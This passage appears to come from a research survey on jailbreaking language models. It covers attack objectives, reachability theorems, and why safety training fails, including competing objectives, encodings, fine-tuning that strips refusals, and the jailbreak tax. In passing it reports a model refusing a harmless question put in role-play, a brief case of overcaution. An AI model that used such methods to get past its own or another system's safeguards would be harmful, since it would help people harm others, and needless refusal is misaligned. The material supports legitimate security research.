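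Huang, Hu and colleagues (*NonTextual Target Attack*, 2025) also dropped the target text. They use a guard classifier, a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe, and maximise the probability it assigns to "unsafe". They report an average success rate of 96.8% on recent models after only 100 search steps, and say that other judges also rate the prompts as successful.

Searching for target strings and searching for a high average score turn out to be closely related. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood*, proved that the best small change to s for raising the average score is also the best small change for raising the log-probability of a particular mix of target replies. Each reply's weight in the mix is

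π(y) = p(y | x⊕s) · J(x, y) / E[J],

so replies count for more if they are both likely and harmful. In symbols,

∇ log E[J] = Σ π(y) · ∇ log p(y | x⊕s), summed over all replies y,

where ∇ stands for the rate of change as s varies. The proof is short. The rate of change of E[J] is Σ J · ∇p, and ∇p equals p · ∇ log p. Dividing by E[J] gives the result.

Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time, gives a vague answer that scores 0.2 in 9% of cases, and gives a detailed answer that scores 1 in the remaining 1%. The average score is 0.018 + 0.010 = 0.028, so the vague answer gets 64% of the weight, the detailed one 36% and the refusal none. As the search succeeds and detailed answers become more common, the weights shift towards them. An attacker who fixes one target string at the start therefore uses a crude version of this objective, in which the weights never change. Even with the theorem, it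 is hard to sample from this mix when harmful replies are rare, and Xu and colleagues' own attack only approximates it.

### Wrong for one input or banned for all

All these objectives differ from misclassification in a more basic way. "Dog" is the right label for a picture of a dog and the wrong one for a picture of a cat, so a classifier's output can be wrong only relative to its input. Instructions for making a nerve agent are something a developer wants its model never to write, whatever the user typed. If x′ is the altered input, the two kinds of failure are:

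misclassification: f(x′) ≠ the true label of x′

banned output: f(x′) is in H, a fixed set of harmful outputs.

The limit ε on the size of a change was meant to keep the true label the same. The second condition involves no true label, so it needs no such limit. Rando and colleagues make this point and describe how attackers use the freedom to invent role-play scenarios, write very long prompts, add strings of gibberish, or steer the model over several turns of conversation.

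Some attacks on language models still limit the input, but for a different reason. Huang and colleagues keep the original request and add only a short piece of text, so that the harmful reply stays relevant to what the attacker asked. Geisler and colleagues say this limit is not strictly necessary, because the judge can check whether the reply is relevant.

Without the limit, the guarantees that researchers had proved for classifiers no longer apply. These have the form

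f(x + d) = f(x) for every change d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

If ε is large enough to allow every possible change to the input, the formula requires the model to give the same output for every input, which would make it useless. According to Rando and colleagues, defenders of language models rely instead on measures such as training against known attacks and filtering text, and nobody can say precisely how much security these provide.

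A guarantee for unlimited inputs is still possible if it concerns the output. In Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, the aim is to keep a specialised chatbot, such as a health adviser, on its subject. A large model L proposes a reply y of N tokens. A small guide model G, trained only on text about the subject, computes the probability G(y) without seeing the user's prompt. The system releases the reply only if L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) · G(y), where k sets how strict the test is. If it rejects T replies in a row, it declines to answer. The probability that the whole system, M, gives any particular reply then satisfies

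M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y) for every input x.

Nothing the attacker types can raise the right-hand side, because the guide never sees it.

Emde and colleagues suggest a bound of about 10⁻⁹ for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden reply a year. But the bound applies to each reply separately. If there are 10⁷⁰ forbidden replies, each could have a probability below one in a billion and the model could still be almost certain to produce one of them. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute the total probability, and they test their bounds on samples of off-topic text. The method also needs a narrow subject, such as the medical questions and Shakespeare's plays used in two of their tests. A guide for a general-purpose assistant would have to learn from almost every kind of text, so it would be much less likely to assign harmful text a low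 probability.

### Asking a model to repeat harmful text

A user can paste in a harmful passage and ask the model to repeat it. If the model does, its output is in the banned set, so the attack succeeds under the definition above even though the user already had the text. Rando and colleagues call such attacks trivial and use them to show that "any input that leads to harmful content" is too broad a definition of an attack.

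*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises the rules that OpenAI published for its models in February 2025 and has since reorganised. Those rules allowed a model to transform material such as hazardous information if the user had supplied it, but prohibited sexual content involving minors even in that case. The same output could therefore be acceptable or forbidden depending on the input, which is one reason to let the judge J see both.

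*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) takes another approach. It records how a system responds to a plain hazardous request, then checks whether the system behaves worse when a tester disguises the request. This avoids crediting a jailbreak for something the system would have done anyway, but it does not measure what the attacker gained.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure that gain directly. If the attacker gives the correct answer to a dangerous question probability b before the conversation and c after it, the gain is

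c · log(c / b).

An attacker who moves from a one-in-four guess to 90% confidence gains 0.9 × log 3.6, or about 1.15 using natural logarithms. The gain is zero if the attacker gets back text they already had, because c equals b and log 1 is zero.

This measure also captures harm that the banned set misses, because a model can help an attacker without writing anything forbidden. Glukhov and colleagues had a small model split dangerous multiple-choice questions into harmless-looking ones, put those to a larger model and combine the answers. With Llama 8B as the attacker, the average gain on biology questions was 0.59, compared with 0.28 for a standard jailbreak method, and filters flagged fewer of the exchanges.

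But attackers don't always want information. The racist text that Wallace and colleagues drew from GPT-2 contained no useful information, and would do damage by appearing under a company's name. An attacker who gets a company's chatbot to repeat a slur in public may have achieved their goal. Whether repetition counts as a success therefore depends on the attacker's purpose, which a list of banned outputs does not specify.

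### Whether the problem is still well defined

Rando and colleagues argue that research on attacking and defending language models is not making meaningful progress, partly because nobody has defined the problems clearly. They find success hard to define in all six research areas they consider, and the range of possible attacks hard to limit in five. That range now includes changes to the model itself. Researchers did not count retraining an image classifier to make it inaccurate as an attack, because doing so would be trivial. But retraining a language model to remove its refusals is a real threat, because the attacker only needs to get harmful information out of it.

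One objection is that the field has finally turned to the right problem. On this view, researchers could have invented simplified exercises for language models too, such as jailbreaks limited to a fixed number of added words, but they mostly chose to study attackers without such limits because real attackers don't have them.

This objection is strong about the range of attacks, because Gilmer and colleagues found little to justify the old limit. It is much weaker about the definition of success, because someone has to judge each new reply from a language model separately. The requirement that harmful output be improbable for every input is precise once someone has specified which outputs are harmful, but nobody knows how to specify that in general.

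Rando and colleagues also discuss the argument that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than misclassification, because a language model only has to avoid certain outputs altogether, while a classifier has to answer "guacamole" for pictures of guacamole and never for pictures of cats. They reply that the same dangerous knowledge can appear in many different wordings, or in pieces that look harmless, as in Glukhov and colleagues' experiment.

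They recommend that researchers say whether a paper is meant to demonstrate a real security problem or to advance scientific understanding. A demonstration can be worthwhile without an exact definition of harm if the danger is clear. For scientific work, they recommend narrower problems with formal definitions. One candidate is making the model produce an exact target string. A program can check the result without a judge, but few real attackers need one particular string word for word.

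## Can some input draw any chosen output from a language model?

An attacker who wants an exact string from a model can fail because the search misses an input that works or because no such input exists. If safety training could ensure that no input leads to a dangerous text, a better search wouldn't help the attacker. Several theorems and experiments since 2023 bear on whether safety training can do this.

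When a model samples its output, any prompt can produce any text by chance, though the odds are usually negligible. The more useful question is therefore whether some input makes the chosen text likely, or certain when the program always takes the most probable token. The answer depends on what the attacker controls. An attacker who can set the numbers inside the model's input layer can force long passages word for word. There is no proof that an attacker who can only type can force any chosen text exactly, but there is a theorem about kinds of behaviour.

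### Why a layer can reach every output

*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) treats a trained network as a function f from inputs to outputs. The function is surjective if every possible output y has at least one input x with f(x) = y. For example, x³ is surjective on the real numbers, but x² is not, because no real number has a square of −1.

A language model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the GPT family and most of its relatives, each part of a layer rescales its input to a standard size, transforms the result, and adds it back to the original input. The rescaling is called pre-layer normalisation (LN below) and the adding back is a residual connection. Together they give

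g(x) = x + f(LN(x)).

The rescaling limits how large the second term can get. Suppose x were a single number and the second term always lay between −2 and 2. As x moved from far below zero to far above it, g(x) would too, without jumping, so it would take every value in between.

With many dimensions, the argument uses Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which states that a continuous map from a solid ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was. Let M be the maximum length of f(LN(x)), and let y be any target. The attacker needs an x that satisfies x = y − f(LN(x)). The right-hand side has length at most M + ‖y‖, so it maps the ball of that radius into itself. By Brouwer's theorem, some point x* in the ball satisfies x* = y − f(LN(x*)), and so g(x*) = y.

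The proof assumes only that f is continuous. Safety training changes f, but the new f is also continuous, so the layer can still produce every output. A stack of surjective layers is also surjective, so the result extends to a whole transformer, the design used by nearly all current language models.

Without the residual connection, the result can fail. Softmax attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, outputs a weighted average of vectors. Jiang and Haghtalab show that for a substantial range of parameter settings, a very large vector at the second position gets a weight that shrinks faster than the vector grows. The second output then stays within bounds whenever the first does, so no input can produce such a first output together with a second output beyond those bounds. They prove similar negative results for plain two-layer networks.

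Even if some input can produce any final vector, the model may still be unable to output every token. The model picks its next token by comparing the final vector with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. Jiang and Haghtalab can guarantee that a token scores highest only if its stored vector matches itself better than it matches any other token's. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) notes that a known problem, the softmax bottleneck, can prevent a language model from predicting some tokens.

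### A 2025 news sentence from a 2019 model

Jiang and Haghtalab tested the idea on GPT-2. They chose twenty sentences from *New York Times* articles published in 2025, six years after GPT-2's release, and 25 strings of random words. They then searched for input vectors that would produce each text, one position at a time, using 200 steps of gradient descent per token. The search succeeded on all 45 texts, including a 37-word news sentence, and took about ten seconds per token.

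In copyright disputes, people often cite a model's ability to reproduce a sentence as evidence that its developer trained it on that sentence. GPT-2 could not have trained on these articles, so such evidence is weak when someone has tuned the input to produce the sentence.

The experiment is limited as a demonstration of an attack because the program supplied a separately tuned vector for every output token. In ordinary use, the attacker controls only the prompt, and the model's own tokens become its later inputs.

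Jiang and Haghtalab prove that this difference matters. They consider an idealised model that feeds its output vector b₁ straight back in to get a second output b₂. Each layer adds only a limited amount to what it receives, so

‖b₂ − b₁‖ ≤ C

for some constant C, whatever the prompt. Pairs of vectors further apart than C are unreachable. This does not identify any text that a real model can't write, because a real model turns b₁ into a token before continuing. But it shows that surjectivity can disappear once the model has to continue from its own output.

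The larger limit is that the main theorem applies only if the attacker controls the input embeddings. A person who types a prompt can choose only among the fixed token vectors. With a vocabulary of 50,000, these are isolated points in a continuous space, and the x* in the proof can lie anywhere between them. The theorem does not apply to typed prompts, as Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge, so it does not prove that every chatbot can be jailbroken.

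The proof applies more directly to systems with continuous inputs. An image generator that starts from random noise and follows a fixed procedure can produce any image, given the right starting noise. One published design of robot controller can produce almost any sequence of movements, given the right sequence of sensor readings. The proof shows that training alone can't make a dangerous movement impossible, but it doesn't show that a real camera or sensor could ever record the readings needed to cause one. Jiang and Haghtalab draw a similar lesson for language models and argue that developers should not rely on safety training without separate filters.

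### How much text one input vector can fix

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured the control that an attacker gets from a few vectors when the model does write the rest by itself. The attacker may change the vectors of the first a tokens in the input. The model then generates text, always taking the most probable token, and the attack succeeds if the output matches a string of random tokens exactly. The longest string that the attacker could force about half the time grew in proportion to a:

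t_max = κ·a.

The constant κ is the number of output tokens that one controlled vector can fix.

| Model | Numbers in each input vector | Output tokens fixed per vector (κ) | Input numbers needed per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 512 | 24 | 21 |
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 36 | 21 |
| Pythia 410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 24 |
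| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 43 | 48 |

The largest Pythia model is about forty times the size of the smallest, but for every model the attacker had to control between 15 and 24 input numbers to fix each output token. Fort also expressed this ratio in bits. Each input number has 16 bits, and choosing one token from about 50,000 takes 15.6 bits. For the smallest model, the attacker controlled 512 numbers, or 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits, to fix 24.2 tokens, or 24.2 × 15.6 ≈ 378 bits. This is about 22 bits of input for each bit of output.

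The attack weakened only slowly as the distance between the controlled vector and the target grew. On the smallest model, up to 100 tokens of unrelated text between them made no visible difference. With 2,000 tokens between them, one vector could still determine about eight target tokens.

Newer models allow much more control. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a single input vector for each text and left the model unchanged. One vector was enough for Llama-3.1-8B to reproduce up to 1,568 tokens from a book. They required the model to predict 99% of the tokens correctly, but gave it the correct preceding text for each prediction, which makes the test easier than Fort's. Results were the same for fan fiction published after the model's release, so memorised books don't explain them.

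There is a ceiling on this kind of control, because a vector cannot specify more than it can store. With d numbers of b bits each and a vocabulary of V tokens, the number of arbitrary tokens L is at most

L ≤ d·b / log₂ V.

For Llama-3.2-1B, whose vectors have 2,048 numbers, that comes to about 1,931 tokens. Kuratov and colleagues reached 512 tokens of ordinary prose and 316 of random words on that model. In *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) used two trained vectors to get hundreds of accurate tokens from an unchanged model in a single pass, rather than one token at a time.

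Most users of commercial models can't set these vectors. But Fort suggests that attackers could influence them in models that receive images as vectors placed among those of the text, and in retrieval systems that insert documents as vectors rather than as words.

### What typed prompts can reach

An attacker who can only type text has far fewer inputs to choose from. Suppose a model always takes the most probable token, so that each prompt leads to one output. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts, which can produce at most one in 10⁴²³ of the 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token outputs. Allowing longer prompts raises this limit, and the limit doesn't determine whether any particular text can be produced.

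Researchers have borrowed a framework for this problem from control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and cruise control. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) called a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting text makes the model produce it with a probability close to one. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) dropped the restriction to meaningful sentences, making the framework better suited to attackers who use gibberish. They fix a text x₀ and let the attacker put up to k tokens in front of it. The reachable set contains every output that some such prompt can produce.

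Their theorem gives a condition under which a single attention layer can't produce a target output. The fixed text contributes a component that points away from that output. If the component is longer than k·γ, where γ depends on the layer's weights and the fixed text, no prompt of k tokens can cancel it. This threshold rises with prompt length, so the theorem rules out fewer outputs for longer prompts. It applies only to one layer's output vectors, so it can't be used to prove that a complete model will never write a given sentence.

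Bhargava and colleagues then searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make a chosen token the model's top choice after a passage from Wikipedia. They tested three models from 2023, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. They succeeded more than 97% of the time for the passage's actual next token, and at least 85% of the time for the model's 75 most likely tokens. When they drew targets evenly from the whole range of likelihood, they reached 46% of them on Falcon-7b. Prompts of four tokens or fewer sometimes made one of the least likely tokens the most likely.

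A defender therefore can't rely on an output being improbable under ordinary prompts. But these results concern a single output token, and an attacker usually wants a long passage. Fort tried typed attacks on the smallest Pythia model, with targets of one, two and four random tokens, and needed roughly eight typed tokens for each output token. At that rate, a random string of 100 tokens would take a prompt of about 800 tokens. Controlling one vector could fix 24 output tokens on the same model, which led Fort to describe converting text into tokens as, in some sense, a very powerful defence.

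### Behaviours instead of exact texts

Most attackers don't need an exact string. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a result about kinds of behaviour, and it does apply to typed prompts. They give every sentence a score from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good, and describe the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

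P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊.

Here P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before anyone has typed anything. Safety training may make α tiny. But a prompt s changes the balance between the two, and the ratio of bad to good becomes

α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s).

A prompt shifts the model towards the bad component if that component is much more likely than the good one to generate the prompt. In effect, the prompt serves as evidence about what sort of text the model is continuing.

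The theorem needs two assumptions about the mixture. The bad component must behave badly on average, with a score of at most some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. It must also stay distinguishable from the good one, so that each further sentence drawn from P₋ favours P₋ by a factor of at least e^β on average. Some prompt then brings the model's expected score below γ + ε, and the number of sentences it needs is

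(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β.

Wolf and colleagues estimate from Llama models that log(1/α) lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. If log(1/α) = 20, β = 10 and ε = 0.1, the bad component starts with a weight of about two in a billion, yet the formula gives (20 + 2.3 + 1.4) / 10, or about 2.4 sentences. Training that made α another thousand times smaller would add only 0.7 of a sentence.

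Other precautions also force the attacker to write a longer prompt but don't block the attack. If the operator puts text encouraging good behaviour before the conversation, the attacker's prompt has to grow in proportion to that text. Choosing the best of n replies adds log n / β to the prompt's length, which is less than half a sentence for n = 100 in the example. In a conversation, the model's own refusals become part of the text it continues, so the attacker has to write enough to outweigh them.

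In an experiment on Llama 2 13B chat, Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of the model to show the negative side of the trait agreeableness, then used the copy's sentences as prompts for the original model. The original began to behave the same way after about three sentences, close to what the theory predicted. They also found that β was about five times larger in the safety-trained model than in the version without that training, which led them to conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt.

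The theorem depends on assumptions that are missing from its common summary, which is that a long enough prompt can draw out any behaviour with a non-zero probability. Every string has a non-zero probability under sampling, but a string that appears only by chance may not belong to a persistent component that a prompt could strengthen. The guarantee also covers only the next sentence, while an attacker may need several pages of correct instructions. Disagreeable remarks from a 2023 chatbot are also very different from the outputs that developers now work hardest to prevent. The theorem is most convincing for broad traits such as rudeness or prejudice, where a few sentences can set the tone of what follows.

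### Internal tampering and typed attacks

Researchers with full access to a model can change its behaviour by adding a vector to its internal states as it runs, a technique called activation steering. Changing those states along a single direction can be enough to switch refusals on or off. These results do not by themselves prove that safety training is also fragile against people who can only type prompts.

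*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that this inference does not hold. It builds on earlier work showing that different prompts almost surely lead to different internal states, a property called injectivity. Injectivity doesn't guarantee that every state has a prompt that produces it, and most states can't have one, because prompts are countable while the states fill a continuous space. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends injectivity to the probabilities a model assigns to its next token.

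Mishra and colleagues showed that steering almost surely moves a model into a state that no prompt can produce. This holds for both random steering vectors and those that researchers usually extract from a model. Even if a vector is designed to match a real prompt's state at one token, the states almost surely differ at the next. In tests on three widely used open models, they found no prompt that reproduced the steered states.

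They conclude that evaluators should report steering attacks separately from prompt attacks, which seems right. But the theorem concerns exact internal states, whereas an attacker cares about the output text. Mezentsev and Oseledets found that many different input vectors can produce the same passage. A typed prompt might therefore produce the same harmful answer as steering, through a different internal state.

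### What a reachable text is worth to an attacker

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that an input exists but gives no method for finding it, and in the worst case the search could take too long for any computer. This gives a defender little protection, because an attacker needs only some cases to be easy, and ordinary gradient descent found inputs for all 45 of the GPT-2 texts. Wolf and colleagues' proof builds its prompt by sampling from the bad component, which no attacker can isolate, but a retrained copy of the model worked as a substitute in their experiment. A failed search does not prove that no input exists. Some of the 54% of tokens that Bhargava and colleagues could not reach on Falcon-7b may have been reachable by prompts that their program missed.

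An attacker must already have a text y to solve for the input that yields it. Jiang and Haghtalab compare this to asking a model to repeat something, which can't reveal a stranger's address or a weapon design that the attacker doesn't know. The method can still be useful against robots, because an attacker may know exactly what path would make a drone hit a target and lack only a way to make someone else's drone fly it. Many jailbreaks require the attacker to know only part of the output. Those of Zou and colleagues, for example, force an agreeing opening and leave the model to write what the attacker doesn't know.

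Surjectivity also does not imply skill. The function that returns its input unchanged is surjective but can't do anything useful. With the right vectors, GPT-2 could presumably print a correct proof of a theorem far beyond its ability, but the person who chose the vectors would have supplied the mathematics. In Kuratov and colleagues' experiment, one vector could make Llama-3.1-8B output a chosen text of 792 tokens if the text was random words and 1,568 tokens if it was ordinary prose, although the vector supplied about the same amount of information in both cases. The model's knowledge of language made up the difference. An attacker who wants a working program, or an answer that they could not have written themselves, depends on what the model contributes.

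## Why does an attacker now want the model to work well?

An attacker who asks a language model for malicious software gains nothing if the model agrees but writes code that doesn't run. A spammer, by contrast, benefits whenever a filter mistakes spam for legitimate mail. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, treat this as a key difference between jailbreaks, which are meant to bring out an unsafe capability, and earlier attacks with adversarial examples, which are meant to cause an error.

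An attacker who wants any wrong label from a classifier succeeds whenever the classifier errs. A jailbreaker needs two things to happen:

P(useful answer) = P(the model answers) × P(the answer is correct, given that it answers).

Safety training lowers an attacker's chance of jailbreaking a model. When a jailbreak succeeds, the value of the output to the attacker depends on how good the model is, so a developer who improves the model also improves what the attacker gets.

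This reversal has exceptions among attacks on both language models and image classifiers. The users who got Tay to post abuse didn't need it to be particularly capable. Elsayed and colleagues described an attacker who already wanted an image classifier to work well, but at a task its owner had never intended.

### A fourth goal for attackers

In NIST's taxonomy, an attacker who violates integrity makes a system "misperform against its intended objectives". This definition fits a spammer much better than a jailbreaker, so Vassilev and colleagues list misuse enablement as a separate goal for generative AI. Misuse enablement covers deliberate attempts to get around "technical restrictions imposed by the GenAI system's owner". Their main example is a restriction meant to prevent outputs that could harm other people, which may come from the system prompt or from safety training.

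Vassilev and colleagues link the new goal to the growing abilities of generative models. Developers had to manage harmful uses of these more capable models, so they added technical restrictions, and these gave attackers something new to get around. A spam filter's owner has little reason to add such restrictions, because a label of "spam" or "legitimate" is not much use to a criminal. Reprogramming showed that classifiers can be misused in principle, but such misuse was never common enough to need its own category.

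The previous edition of the taxonomy had a different name and definition for this goal. Robust Intelligence (2024), a security company that worked on that edition, describes "abuse violations", in which attackers use a model's capabilities to create harmful media or content that supports cyberattacks. The 2025 definition is based on the owner's restrictions instead of particular harms. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the same techniques work for many kinds of misuse, so classifying attacks doesn't require deciding which uses are harmful.

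Defining misuse enablement as circumventing a restriction makes the category easier to apply, but it no longer depends on how dangerous the help is. The category includes getting homework help from an airline's chatbot, which circumvents a restriction but hurts nobody, and excludes getting help with a weapon from a model that has no safeguards to circumvent.

### Who is harmed

| Attack | What the attacker needs from the model | Who is harmed |
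|---|---|---|
| Spam that gets past a filter | A wrong label | The email service and its customers |
| Malware that gets past a detector | A wrong label | The owner of the infected computer |
| Jailbreak for help with fraud or a weapon | A correct and useful answer | People outside the conversation |
| Instruction hidden in an email to an assistant | Competent work for the wrong person | The assistant's user |

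When a classifier fails, the people who rely on it suffer, so they have a reason to notice and complain. A user who jailbreaks a language model has no such reason, because they got what they asked for. A fraud victim may never learn that a language model wrote the letter, let alone which one. The developer may face bad publicity or a lawsuit, but most of the damage falls on people who have no contact with the company.

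An attacker who wants a model's output can also choose which model to use. A spammer has to fool the filter that protects the recipient's inbox, but someone who wants instructions for a weapon can use any model that can write accurate ones, including one running on their own computer.

### Why the forbidden skill is still there

Safety training mainly teaches a model when to refuse and leaves most of the knowledge from its first stage of training intact. Removing that knowledge would be a much stronger defence, because a jailbreak cannot extract knowledge the model doesn't have. Researchers have tried to do this through unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model lose its knowledge of a subject. Rando and colleagues describe two obstacles. Knowledge useful for making a biological weapon overlaps with ordinary biology and virology, which developers want to keep. Also, a model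 that can no longer produce a piece of information may still hold it in its parameters, so a failure to answer doesn't show that the unlearning worked.

### Two causes of jailbreaks

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety training fails to keep these skills locked away. They call the first one competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets these aims against each other. The conflict exists even in the formula that OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. In simplified form, the training tries to

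maximise R − β·D + γ·L.

R scores how much people would approve of the answers, including their safety. D measures how far the model has moved from its earlier behaviour, and L measures how well it still predicts ordinary text. The weights β and γ keep the model from losing its general abilities, but they also limit how far it can move towards safety. A larger model trained on the same formula would have the same trade-off.

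The other cause is mismatched generalisation. The first stage of training covers many more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may therefore understand a request in an unusual form, such as an encoding that never appeared in its safety training, without having learned to refuse it.

Wei and colleagues used these ideas to design attacks and tested 30 methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, the leading models of early 2023. They used 32 harmful requests based on the companies' own safety tests and labelled the replies by hand. Without an attack, GPT-4 complied with 3% of the requests and Claude with none. A combination of simple methods raised these rates to 94% for GPT-4 and 81% for Claude. For every request, at least one method worked on each model. On 317 other requests that the researchers had not looked at beforehand, at least one of the three best methods worked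 for 96% of them on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude.

The most informative results come from comparing nearly identical attacks. When researchers told GPT-4 to avoid the usual wording of a refusal, it complied with 25% of requests. When they reversed those rules, it complied with none. This supports the idea of competing objectives, because the two prompts differed mainly in whether following the instructions conflicted with refusing.

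The best evidence for mismatched generalisation comes from comparing models. Requests in a common text encoding succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4. They almost always failed on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, because it failed to interpret 91% of them. GPT-4's greater ability had created a weakness that GPT-3.5 Turbo lacked. However, Wei and colleagues could not inspect the companies' training data, and they describe their confirmation of both causes as indirect.

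### How the two causes have held up

The explanation became standard. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) applied it to models that take images as well as text, and Vassilev and colleagues use it to classify jailbreaks written by hand. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reported experimental support for mismatched generalisation, using attacks that combined techniques a model could resist individually.

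However, wide use is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, and the two causes are defined so loosely that they can explain almost any jailbreak after the fact. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) attributes the success of attacks spread over several turns of conversation to both causes, because training rewards the model for following instructions across turns and its safety training contained few such conversations. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the account a prominent hypothesis and notes that researchers still don't understand well why particular attacks work.

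Wei and colleagues expected larger models to understand more kinds of disguised request, which would give safety training more to cover. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) later found, in an Anthropic study titled *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could not.

Developers no longer rely on safety training alone. Anthropic also runs guard classifiers that check each exchange, and most of the 28 jailbreaks in the 2026 study almost never got past the current classifier. This partly supports Wei and colleagues' advice that safeguards should be about as sophisticated as the model they protect. Their finding that training against known attacks is not enough still matters. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack they tried, but other methods worked, and the model even refused a harmless question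 when it came in a role-play prompt.

### Retraining as an attack

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. It can easily make a classifier inaccurate, but a spammer would gain nothing by ruining a private copy of a filter, because the victim's email still goes through the original.

A private copy of a language model is just as useful to a fraudster as the original, because the victims never use the model themselves. The attacker only needs to remove the model's refusals while keeping its skills. Vassilev and colleagues call this fine-tuning circumvention. It requires either a model whose parameters anyone can download or a company that lets customers fine-tune its models.

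A fine-tuning attack can require little data and time. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier work in which training on 100 malicious examples removed a model's safeguards while preserving its other abilities. Another group needed 340 examples for GPT-4. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports that producing a version of GPT-4.1 without refusals through OpenAI's fine-tuning service took less than an hour, including ten minutes of an engineer's time.

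Screening customers' training data for harmful material can't fully protect a model, because training on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken refusals, sometimes without the customer intending it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which an attack substantially weakened the safeguards of small models using only harmless question-and-answer pairs, which a filter for harmful content would not have caught.

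An attacker can fine-tune a downloadable model without going through a company. Researchers have tried to build models that resist fine-tuning, but Rando and colleagues point out that such defences are hard to test, because the attacker can change both the prompt and the model, and a model often has a thousand times as many parameters as an input has numbers. A failed attack may only mean that the tester chose poor settings. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that these defences still fail.

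*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) starts from these failures and provides tools for removing an open model's safeguards and measuring what the model can do without them. This is a sensible way to assess a downloadable model, because anyone who runs it can remove its safeguards.

Retraining can still damage the skills the attacker wants. *TamperBench* (2026) found that retraining on more harmful examples made a model more likely to produce harmful text but could also reduce its abilities. Some jailbreaks also reduce a model's abilities.

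### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Jailbreak Tax* whether a jailbroken model is as competent as one that never refused. This is hard to test with dangerous requests because few people can tell a good bomb design from a bad one, and developers rarely release a version of the model without safety training for comparison.

The researchers avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons, 1,000 school maths problems, and competition maths problems of increasing difficulty. They then made versions of Llama 3.1 refuse either biology or maths, using a system prompt or fine-tuning, and applied eight kinds of jailbreak. The original model provided the baseline. The tax is the share of its accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

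tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / baseline accuracy.

Accuracy after the jailbreak counts only questions that the model answered, which separates the quality of the answers from the rate of refusals.

The 70-billion-parameter Llama normally solved 93.9% of the school maths problems. One jailbreak uses another language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. Although the researchers told that model not to change the question itself, the jailbreak reduced Llama's accuracy to about 8%, a relative drop of 91%. Llama had stopped refusing, so a test that counted refusals would have recorded the jailbreak as a success.

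Accuracy stayed close to the baseline after the other attacks: fine-tuning, a long prompt full of example answers, and a simple instruction cancelling the original ban. These results are the clearest evidence that the model keeps the skill even when it refuses to use it. If the training had erased the skill, no attack could have restored it so fully. However, the researchers had added the refusals themselves, with light methods, and a developer's full safety training might damage the skill more.

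To address this concern, they tested Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safeguards. They reworded maths problems to mention bombs or drug smuggling, which made the model refuse most of them. They also made a second set about unicorns and magic potions, to check that strange wording alone did not confuse the model. Two of the jailbreaks got answers more than 99% of the time, and accuracy fell by up to 26%.

A jailbreak's success rate did not predict its tax. For example, an attack that gets past refusals 90% of the time but has an 80% tax yields only 18% as many correct answers as the unrestricted model, while one that gets past them 40% of the time with no tax yields 40% as many. The second attack is better for the attacker, although it would rank far lower by success rate alone.

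### Stronger models lose less

Nikolić and colleagues found no sign that jailbreaks reduced the performance of more capable models any less. The largest Llama, with 405 billion parameters, lost about as much as the smaller ones. A year later, Zhu and colleagues tested five Claude models and found that the more capable ones did lose less. They used 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards, and five sets of biology and science questions.

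| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of accuracy lost | 33.1% | 7.7% |
| Average loss in percentage points | 20.4 | 7.1 |

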